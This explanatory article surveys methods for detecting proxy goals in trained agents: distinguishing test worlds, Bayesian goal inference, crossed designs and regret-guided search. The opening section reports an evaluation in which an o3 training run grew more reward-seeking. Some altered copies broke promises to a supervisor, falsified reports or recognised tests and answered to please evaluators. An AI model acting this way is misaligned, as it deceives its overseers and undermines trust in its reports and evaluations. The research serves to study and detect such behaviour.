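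The team applied this test to four stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They used three choices of coding style and compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, fictional EU laws. They made 36 altered copies of the model at each stage and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. From the first stage to the last, the grader's average lead over each of the three alternatives grew, while the gaps between the alternatives changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others.

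They then tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. One copy had learned that the grader rewards completed tasks and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other had learned that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants completed tasks. At a late stage of training, the first copy broke its promise in 87% of about 300 runs and the second in 9%. At an early stage, the figures were 40% and 24%. On the logit scale, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. A second test, about falsifying reports, showed the same pattern.

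This method separates two goals that went together in training, as moving a landmark does, but it changes the agent rather than its surroundings. The extra training may have side effects, and the agent may not recall the new belief when it matters. If the prompt states the grader's preference instead, some models identify this as a test and choose the answer they predict the evaluator wants.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right party, but on three of four sets of tasks it showed the user-pleasing model leaning slightly towards the grader. The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run of one model family.

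The late model's behaviour changed with its belief about what the grader rewards, in coding style as well as honesty. This is good evidence of a proxy goal, because a habit of breaking promises would have produced similar rates in both copies. The test doesn't show whether the model pursues the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification.

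## How are test worlds chosen so that rival goals predict different behaviour?

A test world separates two goals only if they lead the agent to behave differently there. In CoinRun, it was easy to see that an agent seeking the wall and an agent moving right would take different paths at an open wall. A town with dozens of streets, doors and landmarks is harder to judge by eye, so it helps to have an exact definition of a useful world and a way to calculate how much one walk through it reveals about the agent's goal.

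### Worlds that distinguish a goal from its proxy

Abdel Sadek and colleagues call each possible world a *level* and write it as θ. They write a policy as π and the two goals as reward functions, R for the intended goal and R̃ for the proxy goal. V^R(π; θ) is the average total score that π earns in level θ under R, and V^R̃(π; θ) is the average total score under R̃. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. "Argmax" is the set of policies with the highest score.

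A level is *non-distinguishing* if

argmax_π V^R̃(π; θ) ⊆ argmax_π V^R(π; θ),

which means that every best way of pursuing the proxy is also a best way of pursuing the intended goal. The original post-office towns meet this condition, since every shortest walk to the red door is also a shortest walk to the post office.

For the opposite case, the researchers allow a margin C. Let arg-C-max be the set of policies that score within C of the best. A level is *C-distinguishing* if

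argmax_π V^R̃(π; θ) ⊈ arg-C-max_π V^R(π; θ).

A *distinguishing world* is one in which at least one optimal way of pursuing the proxy goal serves the intended goal badly, and C sets how badly.

Suppose a town has a green-doored post office 20 steps away and a red-doored one 22 steps away. Entering either earns one point and ends the run, and γ is 0.99. Going to the green door earns 0.99^20 = 0.818 points, and going to the red door earns 0.99^22 = 0.802. The shortfall is 0.016, so the town is distinguishing for C = 0 but not for C = 0.1. If the red door is on a bakery instead, an agent that goes there earns nothing, and the town is distinguishing for any C below 0.818.

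Abdel Sadek and colleagues call these levels "possibly" distinguishing because only one of the best proxy policies has to do badly at the intended goal. If two red doors are equally close, one on the post office and one on the bakery, an agent that seeks red doors may pick the post office and look as if it had learned the intended goal. A world in which all of the best proxy policies do badly would be a better test.

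The definition is also one-sided, because its purpose is to identify levels where training can correct the proxy. A tester can sometimes learn from a level that the definition counts as non-distinguishing. If two post offices are equally far away, one with a red door and one with a green door, every best walk to the red door is also a best walk to a post office. But if the agent goes to the green door, that is evidence that its goal is not the red door.

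Even in a distinguishing world, the routes to two goals may be the same for most of the way, so a run that ends early may not show which goal the agent has. Research on *goal recognition design* measures this overlap by the *worst case distinctiveness*, the length of the longest sequence of opening moves that could begin a best plan for either goal. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) gives an example in which removing one permitted move from a grid forces the agent to turn left or right immediately, so its first action reveals its goal. *Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning* (2024) considers opening blocked squares as well as blocking open ones. In the town, the simplest solution is to start the agent between the post office and the bakery, which is especially useful when a generated world lasts only about a minute.

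### How much one walk reveals

Suppose the post office, the red door and the clock tower are equally likely to be the agent's goal. The agent reaches its own goal 90% of the time and divides its errors evenly among the other places. In one test town, only the tower has moved. In the other, the post office has a green door, the bakery has the red one, and the tower stands somewhere else. These are the probabilities of each destination:

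| Agent's goal | Tower moved: post office | Tower moved: tower | All apart: post office | All apart: red door | All apart: tower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post office | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Red door | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Tower | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.9 |

*Bayes' rule* converts a walk into probabilities for the goals. The tester multiplies each goal's earlier probability by the chance that an agent with that goal would have taken the walk, then divides by the total. One visit to the post office in the town with all three apart raises that goal from 33% to 90%. After a second visit, its probability is

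0.9² / (0.9² + 0.05² + 0.05²) = 0.81 / 0.815 = 99.4%.

After two visits to the post office in the other town, the post office and the red door each have a 49.7% probability of being the goal, and the tower has 0.6%. More visits would never separate the first two, because both goals predict the same behaviour in that town.

A tester can compare the towns before running the agent by calculating how much information to expect from one walk. The usual measure of uncertainty is *entropy*, H = Σ p × log₂(1/p), in units called *bits*. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and three equally likely goals have log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. The expected information is the uncertainty about where the agent will go, minus the part that comes from its own errors:

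information = H(destination) − H(destination, given the goal).

If only the tower has moved, the chance of a walk to the post office is (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.633, and the chance of a walk to the tower is 0.367. So

H(destination) = 0.633 × 0.659 + 0.367 × 1.447 = 0.948
H(destination, given the goal) = 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469
information = 0.948 − 0.469 = 0.48 bits.

With all three apart, each destination has a probability of one third, and

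H(destination) = log₂ 3 = 1.585
H(destination, given the goal) = 0.9 × 0.152 + 2 × 0.05 × 4.322 = 0.569
information = 1.585 − 0.569 = 1.02 bits.

Two walks, one in a town with only the tower moved and one in a town with only the red door moved, together yield 0.89 bits of information about the agent's goal. A single walk with all three candidate goals in separate places yields more, so a tester should separate as many candidates at once as possible, provided that the generator produces the requested arrangement.

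The 99.4% depends heavily on the agent's reliability. If the agent reached its own goal only 60% of the time, two visits would raise the probability that the post office is the goal to only 81.8%, and it would take five visits to pass 99%. A tester can estimate reliability in a *control world*, a generated world that matches the test world except that the goal and proxy stay together. The calculation also treats the visits as independent. A policy that always responds to the same images in the same way would repeat its mistakes in an identical town, so each run needs a new street plan.

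The result also depends on which goals are on the list. Suppose the envelope sign, which hangs on the post office in every test town, is a fourth equally likely goal. After two visits, the sign and the post office then each have a probability of 49.8%.

### A wrong goal or no goal

The agent may also have no goal. A program that wanders at random would reach each of the three places a third of the time. If having no goal starts out as likely as each of the three goals, two visits to the post office raise the probability that it is the agent's goal to only 87.5%.

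Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, developed the general form of this comparison, which Langosco and colleagues use in their definition of goal misgeneralization. It averages over every goal R that an agent might have and every fixed rule d that a device might follow:

p_agent(path) = Σ_R p(path | R) × prior(R)
p_device(path) = Σ_d p(path | d) × prior(d).

The prior is the probability that the tester gives each goal or rule before seeing the path. If an agent and a device are equally likely at first, the probability that the path came from an agent is

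p_agent(path) / (p_agent(path) + p_device(path)).

In Orseau and colleagues' grid, a device chooses its next move using only its last move and what is directly in front of it, following a rule such as one that keeps it along walls. There are six kinds of square and four last moves, so a rule has 24 entries, and about 280 trillion rules are possible. An agent usually makes one of the best moves towards its goal but sometimes makes some other move. The method averages over all error rates, so the tester doesn't have to know in advance how often the agent errs.

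Langosco and colleagues checked the formula on a 20-by-20 grid with four types of scripted path. The first went to the goal square in its training position. The second went to that position after the goal had moved, as a policy with a proxy goal would. The third imitated a capability failure by moving at random for 50 steps from an unfamiliar start and following the memorised route only if it happened to cross it. The fourth went to the goal wherever it was.

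| Type of path | −log p_agent | −log p_device | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, path goes to the old position | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Start moved, path wanders | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved, path goes to the new position | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

A lower number in the middle columns means a better explanation. The formula separates a wrong goal from incompetence, since only the wandering path looks like a device, but it gives the second and fourth rows the same probability, so it doesn't separate a wrong goal from the right one. To tell those two apart, the tester can look at the score or apply Bayes' rule to the individual goals, as in the town.

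This check is fairly easy because the scripted paths closely match the behaviour that the formula assumes. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to choose and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. Reducing each walk to one of a few destinations makes the calculation easy, but then the tester can't recognise a goal that fits none of those destinations.

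### Crossed designs

A *crossed design* tests every combination of the features that went together in training. In the town, the red door and the tower can each be at the post office or at the bakery, which gives four arrangements:

| Arrangement | Seeks post office | Seeks red door | Seeks tower | Seeks most familiar features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at the post office (control) | Post office | Post office | Post office | Post office |
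| Tower at the bakery | Post office | Post office | Bakery | Post office |
| Red door at the bakery | Post office | Bakery | Post office | Post office |
| Both at the bakery | Post office | Bakery | Bakery | Bakery |

Each column has a different pattern, so the four towns separate all four explanations.

The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of features. If *k* features are each in one of two places, there are 2^(*k*−1) arrangements, counting arrangements that differ only by swapping the two places as the same. Three features give 4 arrangements, 10 give 512 and 20 give 524,288. Features with more than two versions increase the number further. For example, five door colours, four kinds of building and three landmarks make 60 combinations for a single place.

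The tester needs far fewer towns if the agent follows just one feature. Each feature can have its own pattern of places across the towns, so that any two features are in different places in at least one town. Since *m* towns with two places allow 2^*m* patterns, five towns can separate 20 features, not counting repeats to allow for errors. This method fails if the agent responds to combinations of features. For example, the two middle towns in the table separate the three single features, but they don't separate the goal of reaching the post office from the goal of reaching the place with the most familiar features.

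Features can remain correlated even across many random worlds, so generating such worlds can't replace crossing the features. Mini and colleagues had this problem when they studied which distances affected their mouse's choice between the cheese and the corner. When they analysed the walking distance between the cheese and the corner alone, a longer walk appeared to make the mouse less likely to go for the cheese. When they analysed six related distances together, the same distance appeared to have the opposite effect. Only three of the six effects kept the same sign across 2,000 random divisions of the data. Comparing two mazes gave clearer evidence about one of the distances, the walk to the cheese. The straight-line distances were the same in both mazes, but the mouse was much less likely to choose the cheese in the maze with the longer walk to it.

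Position is also worth varying independently, since an agent may prefer one side. Arghal and colleagues tested for this with GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model that moved through grids written as text. They reflected, rotated and transposed the grids, and swapped the start with the goal. These changes leave the difficulty the same, and none of them significantly affected the agent's performance. The robot policy that usually grasped the upper object in the coffee-making task would probably have failed such a test.

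### Goals that no test can separate

Some descriptions of a goal predict the same behaviour in every possible world. Amin and Singh (2016) call this *representational unidentifiability* in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. (Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring rewards from behaviour.) For example, an agent that gets 1, 2, 3 and 4 points in four places behaves the same as one that gets 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because changing the unit or adding the same amount everywhere doesn't affect its choices.

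Amin and Singh also note that no test can rule out an agent that values every place equally, because every path is equally good for such an agent. A tester who uses Bayes' rule can still make this explanation improbable by assuming that an indifferent agent would move at random.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, study rewards that depend on each move as well as the place it leads to. These rewards allow more kinds of ambiguity, including *potential shaping*, which adds γΦ(next place) − Φ(current place) to the reward for each move, where Φ is any fixed score for places. If Φ is higher near the tower, the agent gains points as it approaches the tower and loses them as it leaves. Over a whole walk, the added terms cancel except for an amount that depends only on the starting place, so the best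 walks stay the same in every town and no test could detect the added terms.

These ambiguities don't matter to a tester who only wants to predict where the agent will go. As Skalse and colleagues explain, ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the evidence leads to the same result in the intended use. But some ambiguities are harmless only in the worlds tested so far. For example, a reward for walking through a wall can have any value without affecting the agent's behaviour while walls are solid, but its value matters once a wall opens.

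Amin and Singh call the other kind of ambiguity *experimental unidentifiability*, where two goals fit the tests so far but would predict different behaviour in some other test. In their example, an agent takes a shortest route to square *x* from every starting point. It may value only *x*, or it may also value square *y*, though less than *x*, and pass through *y* whenever a shortest route to *x* allows it. Moving the walls can show which of these is true.

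A tester who could build any world would need very few. Amin and Singh's method first finds the agent's favourite place by offering choices between pairs of places, which halves the candidates with each world. It finds the least favoured place in the same way. Then it offers the agent a choice between staying at some other place and a lottery between the best and the worst. The tester adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent, which reveals the value of that place. Each world can test every place at once. For 100 places and a precision of 1%, the three searches take about seven worlds each, or about 21 in total.

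The proof assumes that the agent behaves optimally and that the tester can see what it would do from every place. It also requires worlds in which the agent can get from any place to any other in one move, so it shows what is possible in principle rather than how to test an agent in a town.

Two agents with the same goal can also act differently if they expect different results from their actions. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. They construct two internal models of how treatment and blood pressure affect the outcome, and both make the same correct predictions in training. But if a second drug fixes the patient's blood pressure, the two treatments have success rates of 20% and 80% under one model, and 80% and 40% under the other. The AI would choose a different treatment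 depending on which model it had learned, though its goal is the same.

An agent that wants the post office but believes a red door marks one will go to a bakery with a red door, just as an agent that wants the red door would. Letting the run continue after the agent enters might distinguish the two, since an agent that wants the post office has a reason to leave and keep looking. Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when past behaviour rules out a choice in a changed world. Roughly, it is more likely to do so when the new condition was already common in training. So a tester should rearrange familiar things and avoid changing how the world works.

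### Using earlier results to choose the next world

Most testers can build only some kinds of world and have time for only a few. Amin and Singh therefore also tried a method that picks each new world based on earlier results. It keeps track of the rewards that still fit the agent's behaviour, then looks for a world that will rule out many of them even if the agent responds in the least informative way.

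The method for choosing test worlds was tested on simulated agents in 10-by-10 mazes, where the tester could only add or remove walls. One square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. After 25 mazes, the largest error in the estimated value of any square averaged 0.27 points, compared with 0.97 for the better of two ways of choosing mazes at random. With just one maze, even the best of many attempts had an average error above 5.

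Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose worlds by *regret*, which is how far an agent's score in a world falls short of the best achievable score there. They average the regret over the goals that are still possible, weighted by their current probabilities. The next world is the one where even the best single policy has the highest average regret:

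max over worlds T of min over policies π of E_R[V*(R, T) − V(π; R, T)],

where V* is the best achievable score and E_R is the average over possible goals.

For the town's three equally likely goals, suppose that reaching the right place scores 1 and anything else scores 0. If everything is together, one walk satisfies all three goals, so the regret is zero. If only the tower has moved, the best policy is to walk to the post office, which fails for one goal in three, so the regret is 1/3. If all three are apart, any walk fails for at least two goals in three, so the regret is 2/3. The method therefore picks the same town as the calculation in bits. It also avoids towns where the agent can't reach anything, because no policy could score higher there and the regret is zero.

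In a test by Kleine Buening and colleagues, an expert walked to the nearest of three goal squares while avoiding lava. After two walks in each of three chosen mazes, the method found all three goals. Repeating the same maze revealed only the nearest goal, and random mazes also did not reveal all three, partly because some had no solution.

The advantage of choosing test worlds was less consistent in harder tasks. The researchers trained new policies on the inferred rewards and tested them in unfamiliar worlds, on a scale where 0 is a random policy's score and 100 is the expert's. In a continuous maze, policies scored 71 when the test worlds were chosen and 53 when they were random. With HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the scores were 35 for chosen worlds and 40 for random ones, not a clear difference. Choosing carefully probably matters most when each new world takes a lot of effort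 to make and check.

### How far an agent will go out of its way

An agent may care about several things at once. If it values both the post office and the red door, it may go to the post office in some towns and the red door in others. A calculation that allows only one goal would count some of these visits as errors. Orseau and colleagues partly address this by letting an agent switch goals during a walk, with a probability of 1/(*t* + 1) at step *t*. But the agent still pursues only one goal at a time, and the switching doesn't measure how much it values each.

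A tester can measure how much an agent values red doors by varying how far it must detour to reach one. An agent that doesn't value red doors has no reason to take a detour, while an agent that values them a little should take a short detour but not a long one.

Suppose the post office is 30 steps away and worth one point to the agent, and γ is again 0.99. Halfway there, a dead-end street leads to a red door. If the street is 5 steps long, the detour takes 10 steps and reduces the value of reaching the post office from 0.740 to 0.669. The agent would reach the red door at step 20, when a point is worth 0.818, so the detour is worthwhile only if the agent values the door at more than 0.071 / 0.818 = 0.09 points. If the street is 10 steps long, the threshold is 0.135 / 0.778 = 0.17. An agent that takes the short detour but not the long one therefore values the red door 9% to 17% as much as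 the post office.

This conversion requires knowing how much the agent discounts the future. In one of Amin and Singh's mazes, the agent prefers *y* to *x* if *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* is at most 4 steps away, so *y* is worth at least γ⁷ times as much as *x*. That lower bound is 93% if γ is 0.99, but only 21% if γ is 0.8. A tester who doesn't know γ can still compare two proxies by the longest detour the agent will take for each.

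An agent might also enter the side street because it is lost. A matched town with a plain door at the end of the street would show how often this happens. Arghal and colleagues used this kind of control with a key that served no purpose. Their grids had two equally short paths to the goal, one of which passed the key. The control grids were identical but had no key. The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. If it would otherwise have chosen each path equally often, this shows a clear preference for the key when picking it up doesn't lengthen the path.

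In another set of grids, the researchers removed the door that the key had opened. The agent picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves took it towards the key. It also reached the goal in 98.9% of these runs, so measuring only whether it arrived would not have shown that the key sometimes drew the agent towards it.

How long a detour an agent will accept may also depend on where the proxy is, just as Mini and colleagues' mouse was more willing to go for cheese near the top-right corner. If so, a tester would need to repeat the detour test in several parts of the town, because one threshold would not predict the agent's choices everywhere.

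## Can revealing worlds be found without first guessing the proxy?

A tester who has never thought of the envelope sign won't write a prompt that moves it, but can still search for worlds in which the agent scores much lower than it could. This search needs a measure of the intended goal, such as whether the agent entered the post office, but no guess about what the agent pursues instead. If the agent follows the sign, a search that varies the towns widely enough should find one where the sign hangs on another building, and the agent's score will fall there.

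Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied this kind of search as a way to train agents, not to test them. Their search picks the levels an agent learns from, so the agent keeps changing while the search runs. Much of their reasoning also applies to an agent that has finished training, but their success rates don't carry over directly.

### Searching for regret instead of low scores

The search ranks levels by regret, which in symbols is

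G^R(π; θ) = max_π′ V^R(π′; θ) − V^R(π; θ).

Suppose again that the post office is 20 steps away, that entering it earns one point and that γ is 0.99. An agent that seeks red doors might get these scores in four towns:

| Town | Best achievable score | Agent's score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post office has the red door | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0 |
| Bakery has the red door | 0.818 | 0 | 0.818 |
| No road leads to the post office | 0 | 0 | 0 |
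| Agent gets stuck at a fountain | 0.818 | 0 | 0.818 |

A search for low scores can't distinguish the second town from the third, where no agent could have done better. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried such a search in mazes where a mouse looks for cheese. In most settings, about 80% of the mazes it collected were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of the ordinary training mazes. Agents trained with this search did badly even in ordinary mazes.

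Regret doesn't distinguish the second town from the fourth, where the agent's failure is one of capability. The search can find a town where something goes wrong, but the tester still has to look at where the agent went to tell the two apart.

### What the theorems guarantee

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove one theorem about training for a high average score and another about training for low worst-case regret. In both, a share α of the training levels is C-distinguishing, meaning that a policy pursuing the proxy there can lose more than C points, and the rest are non-distinguishing. After training, the share of C-distinguishing levels rises to β. V^R(π; Λ) is policy π's average score over a mix of levels Λ.

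The theorem about average scores assumes that scores run from 0 to 1 and that training finds a policy within ε of the best. If α ≤ ε, some policy that pursues the proxy perfectly satisfies both

V^R(π; Λ_train) ≥ max_π′ V^R(π′; Λ_train) − ε
V^R(π; Λ_deploy) < max_π′ V^R(π′; Λ_deploy) − βC.

A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most one point in each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α. If 1% of training levels are distinguishing and C is 0.8, this policy can come within 0.01 points of the best training score, then lose more than 0.8 points when every level is distinguishing. The theorem shows that such a policy is good enough to pass, but not that training will produce it.

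The other theorem concerns *minimax expected regret*. Here an adversary picks the mix of levels that gives each policy the most regret, and training looks for the policy that keeps this maximum as low as possible. If a policy comes within ε of that minimum, then

V^R(π; Λ_deploy) ≥ max_π′ V^R(π′; Λ_deploy) − ε

for any mix of levels that the adversary could have chosen. An agent that sees the whole level could in principle act optimally in every one, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. The policy's regret is therefore at most ε under every mix, including the one it meets after training.

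An agent that sees a town through a camera may have to look around for the post office, so even the best policy has some regret. The theorem extends to this case, but the guarantee can become much weaker.

Neither theorem requires anyone to name the proxy. But the second requires a space of levels that includes some where the proxy and the intended goal differ, and a reward that correctly favours the intended goal in those levels. A search over towns that all have the envelope sign on the post office would not protect against an agent that follows the sign.

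### How the search worked in three mazes

The researchers tested these ideas with a mouse in mazes of 13 by 13 squares. In *Cheese in the Corner*, the proxy was again the top-left corner. In *Cheese on a Dish*, the cheese usually lay on a dish, and the proxy was to reach the dish. They made the dish easier to learn by including its position six times in the agent's input and the cheese's position only once. *Keys and Chests* was a version of Langosco and colleagues' game, in which collecting keys was the proxy for opening chests. Ordinary levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and most distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests.

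The standard training method, *domain randomization*, draws levels at random from a fixed mix. The researchers compared it with two methods that choose levels by regret. *Prioritized level replay* alternates between the first two steps below, and *ACCEL* adds the third:

1. Draw new levels from the training mix, run the current agent in them and estimate its regret. Keep the levels with the highest regret in a store of 4,096.
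2. Draw levels from the store, train the agent on them and update their regret estimates.
3. Make 12 small random edits to the levels just used, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. Estimate the agent's regret in the edited levels and keep those where it is high.

If the mouse runs to the corner even when the cheese is elsewhere, any level with cheese elsewhere has high regret and stays in the store. The mouse then meets these levels more and more often, until it learns to go to the cheese. ACCEL can also make many variations on one revealing level, which helps when such levels are rare.

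With domain randomization, the mouse pursued the proxy in *Cheese in the Corner* and *Keys and Chests* unless at least about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing. In *Cheese on a Dish*, 1% was enough to prevent this. In *Cheese in the Corner*, 1% was enough for all the regret-based methods, and some needed less. The best combination, ACCEL with exact regret, avoided goal misgeneralization in all three tasks at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

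Longer training was a poor substitute for regret-based methods. In *Cheese on a Dish* with one distinguishing level in 1,000, domain randomization gradually stopped producing the wrong goal after 200 million steps. With rarer distinguishing levels, even 1.5 billion steps of domain randomization helped less than most regret-based methods did in 200 million.

### When the estimate of regret is wrong

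Computing exact regret requires the best achievable score, which the researchers could calculate because they had a complete map of each maze. For *Keys and Chests*, their program compared 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests. They also estimated regret without using the map, by subtracting the agent's current average score in a level from its highest score there during training.

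This estimate failed in *Keys and Chests*, where ACCEL did worse than domain randomization. The distinguishing levels had few chests, so the agent rarely got a high score there by chance. The best score on record was therefore too low, and so was the estimated regret. ACCEL's greater freedom to edit levels probably made this worse by letting the search follow the biased estimates further.

Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) report the same difficulty in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*. They find that existing regret estimates fail to identify challenging levels and that larger environments make the problem worse, and they propose a better estimate. A town is much larger than a maze, so a tester can't assume that a rough estimate will be good enough.

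### Starting with no revealing levels

In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits never moved the cheese away from the corner or the dish, and never changed the numbers of keys and chests, so ACCEL couldn't find distinguishing levels if the training mix had none. The researchers then added a less restricted edit at the end of each sequence. In the two cheese tasks, it put the cheese in a random place, and in *Keys and Chests* it made either the keys or the chests scarce, with equal probability. With these edits, ACCEL filled its store with distinguishing levels and could prevent goal misgeneralization even when the training mix contained none.

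This is the most encouraging result for a tester, since training may never have separated a suspected proxy from the goal. But the researchers knew the proxies when they wrote the edits. Someone might naturally include "Put the cheese anywhere" without suspecting that the corner is the proxy, but an edit that reverses the ratio of keys to chests comes much closer to specifying the proxy. The search can run without anyone knowing which feature the agent follows, but someone has to supply edits that can separate that feature from the goal.

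### From training an agent to testing one

Once the agent is trained, the search no longer has to find enough revealing worlds to change its behaviour. One clear case, repeated a few times, may be enough to expose a proxy. Random sampling may find one if revealing worlds aren't too rare. If 1% of worlds are revealing, 300 random worlds have a 95% chance of including at least one. If only one in 100,000 is revealing, the tester needs about 300,000 worlds for the same chance, and a search guided by regret becomes much more useful.

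But the tester can't estimate regret from the agent's own best score. During training, an agent tries things and sometimes reaches the cheese by accident, but a finished agent that always walks to the red door may never enter the post office. The tester could then wrongly conclude from its record that no better score was possible. The tester needs a *reference*, such as another agent or a person, to show what was achievable.

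Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, used references to test TiZero, a finished agent trained for 45 days to play simulated 11-a-side football. Each level set the starting positions of the ball and 20 players. The search shifted these positions at random and compared TiZero's results with those of 51 references: 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple programs. For each reference and each of 160 areas of the pitch, it kept the level with the highest estimated regret, to collect varied failures instead of many copies of one.

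If the reference outscores the agent, the difference is a lower bound on regret, because an even better policy may exist. In about 90% of the levels the search found, a nominally weaker reference outscored TiZero, according to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025). For example, TiZero mishandled the offside rule and sometimes scored own goals. These are tactical mistakes and don't show that TiZero was pursuing another goal, but the search found them without anyone listing them in advance. Earlier versions of the same agent are also useful references for a goal test, because their success suggests that the agent once had the necessary skill.

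Some methods avoid estimating regret by looking for worlds where the agent succeeds only occasionally. In *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) search a robot simulator by changing object positions, lighting, colours and the camera. They run the policy four times in each world and prefer worlds with a high failure rate. But if all four runs fail, they set the failure rate to zero, since the task may be impossible.

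This rule makes sense for collecting successful runs for further training, but it would discard the clearest evidence of a proxy. In the coffee-making test, GR00T-N1.6 followed colour instructions correctly only 5% of the time. If its runs were independent, all four would fail in 0.95⁴ = 81% of such worlds, and the search would treat those worlds as if the policy had never failed. The same objection applies to *learnability*, which favours levels that an agent solves only some of the time. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses learnability because exact regret is intractable in complex environments. A reference can show that a task is possible even if the tested agent always fails.

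A search for towns where the agent fails will also select some where it failed by chance. If an agent gets lost in 30% of its runs for reasons unrelated to its goal, and is run four times in each town, it will fail every run in about 8 of every 1,000 ordinary towns. The tester should therefore repeat the runs in any town the search selects and ignore the runs that led to its selection. The tester can then vary one feature at a time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did something similar when they kept a maze's walls and the mouse's starting point fixed and moved the cheese through 122 positions. The resulting maps showed blind spots, where the mouse failed to get the cheese.

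### Proposing the goals automatically

A search can show that an agent fails in a town without indicating what it was pursuing. *Concept extrapolation*, the method Armstrong and colleagues used to produce their coin-seeking agent, generates candidate goals. After the usual CoinRun training, the agent explored 50 levels with the coin in a different place. It moved mainly right and saved images from the first 50 steps of each level. The levels were unlabelled, so the agent received no information about reward in them.

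The method compared the new images with rewarded and unrewarded ones from training. It produced two scoring rules that both fitted the original rewards but disagreed about the new images. One rule corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin. A person only had to compare one high-scoring image from each rule to choose between them. When no one made this choice, an agent trained on the average of the two rules collected the coin in 65.42% of test levels, halfway between the standard agent and the agent trained after a person had chosen.

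No one had to specify "go right" as the proxy for the method to work. But the researchers had already moved the coin in the 50 unlabelled levels, so those levels already separated the two goals. The method also draws its candidates from the reward data rather than from the behaviour of the agent under test, so the standard CoinRun agent might have followed a third feature that neither rule captured. The algorithm is proprietary, so it is hard to judge how well it would handle a town with dozens of features.

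The method could complement a search by regret. The search would find towns where the agent fails, concept extrapolation would identify candidate features to explain the failures, and the tester would cross those features in new towns. No study covered here has combined the two.

### Steering a video towards failure

An *action-conditioned video model* predicts the next camera images from the current ones and the agent's actions. In many such models, each prediction starts from random noise, so the same actions can lead to different outcomes. For example, if a robot drops an open bag of coffee beans from high above a table, the beans may spill in some predicted videos and not in others.

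StressDream, a method that Seo, Veer and colleagues (2026) present in *STRESSDREAM*, searches for noise that leads to a failure named in text, such as "the coffee beans spill". A model that understands images and language watches the predicted video and estimates whether the failure occurs. The method then adjusts the noise to raise

log p(yes) − log p(no),

while keeping the noise statistically similar to ordinary random noise. Without this restriction, the search can produce failures that couldn't happen. The researchers confirmed this with a simulated car whose steering randomly reversed, where they could calculate which failures were possible.

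They also collected 100 failed runs from six robot tasks and checked what share of the failures the video model predicted from the same starting images and actions. StressDream raised this share from 54% to 94%. π0.5's success rate rose from 39% to 71% after they fine-tuned it with less weight on demonstrations that StressDream could turn into failures.

With StressDream, the tester names an undesired outcome and, as in a search by regret, doesn't have to guess its cause. However, StressDream evaluates a fixed sequence of actions, so the robot can't react to what the video shows. The tester therefore can't learn from the video whether the robot would have followed a moved object. The search also varies how events unfold from a single starting image, without changing where the objects are in it. StressDream thus tests whether a plan is risky rather than which goal a policy pursues.

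StressDream also depends on what the video model has learned. One driving model had not been trained on collisions, and when the researchers steered it towards a crash, the other car disappeared instead. A single prediction can take several minutes, and each search needed 10 to 20 rounds of adjustment.

### Could prompts replace the level editor?

A tester could use a promptable world generator in the same way by having a language model rewrite a town's description many times, changing the doors, signs, buildings and streets. The tester would run the agent and a reference in each town and keep the descriptions where the reference reached the post office and the agent didn't. Searches through text already work for related problems. Zhao and colleagues describe one that finds prompts that make language models give unsafe answers, and another that finds accurate instructions that robot policies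 fail to follow.

A language model might well move the envelope sign even if nobody suspects that the sign is the proxy, simply because signs are part of a town. Prompts may therefore be better than the maze edits, which could change only the few things their designers had programmed. But a prompt that never mentions the sign leaves its position to the generator, which may put it on the post office every time. The search can also reward the generator's mistakes. If the post office vanishes while the agent is walking, the agent gets a low score whatever its goal.

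*Where World Models Break* (2026) demonstrates this risk. Its search through valid inputs found reproducible failures in the learned simulators themselves. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested seven such simulators in *WorldFailBench* and found substantial gaps in how they represent the failures of robot policies. A search that keeps the lowest scores from hundreds of prompts is likely to collect these errors.

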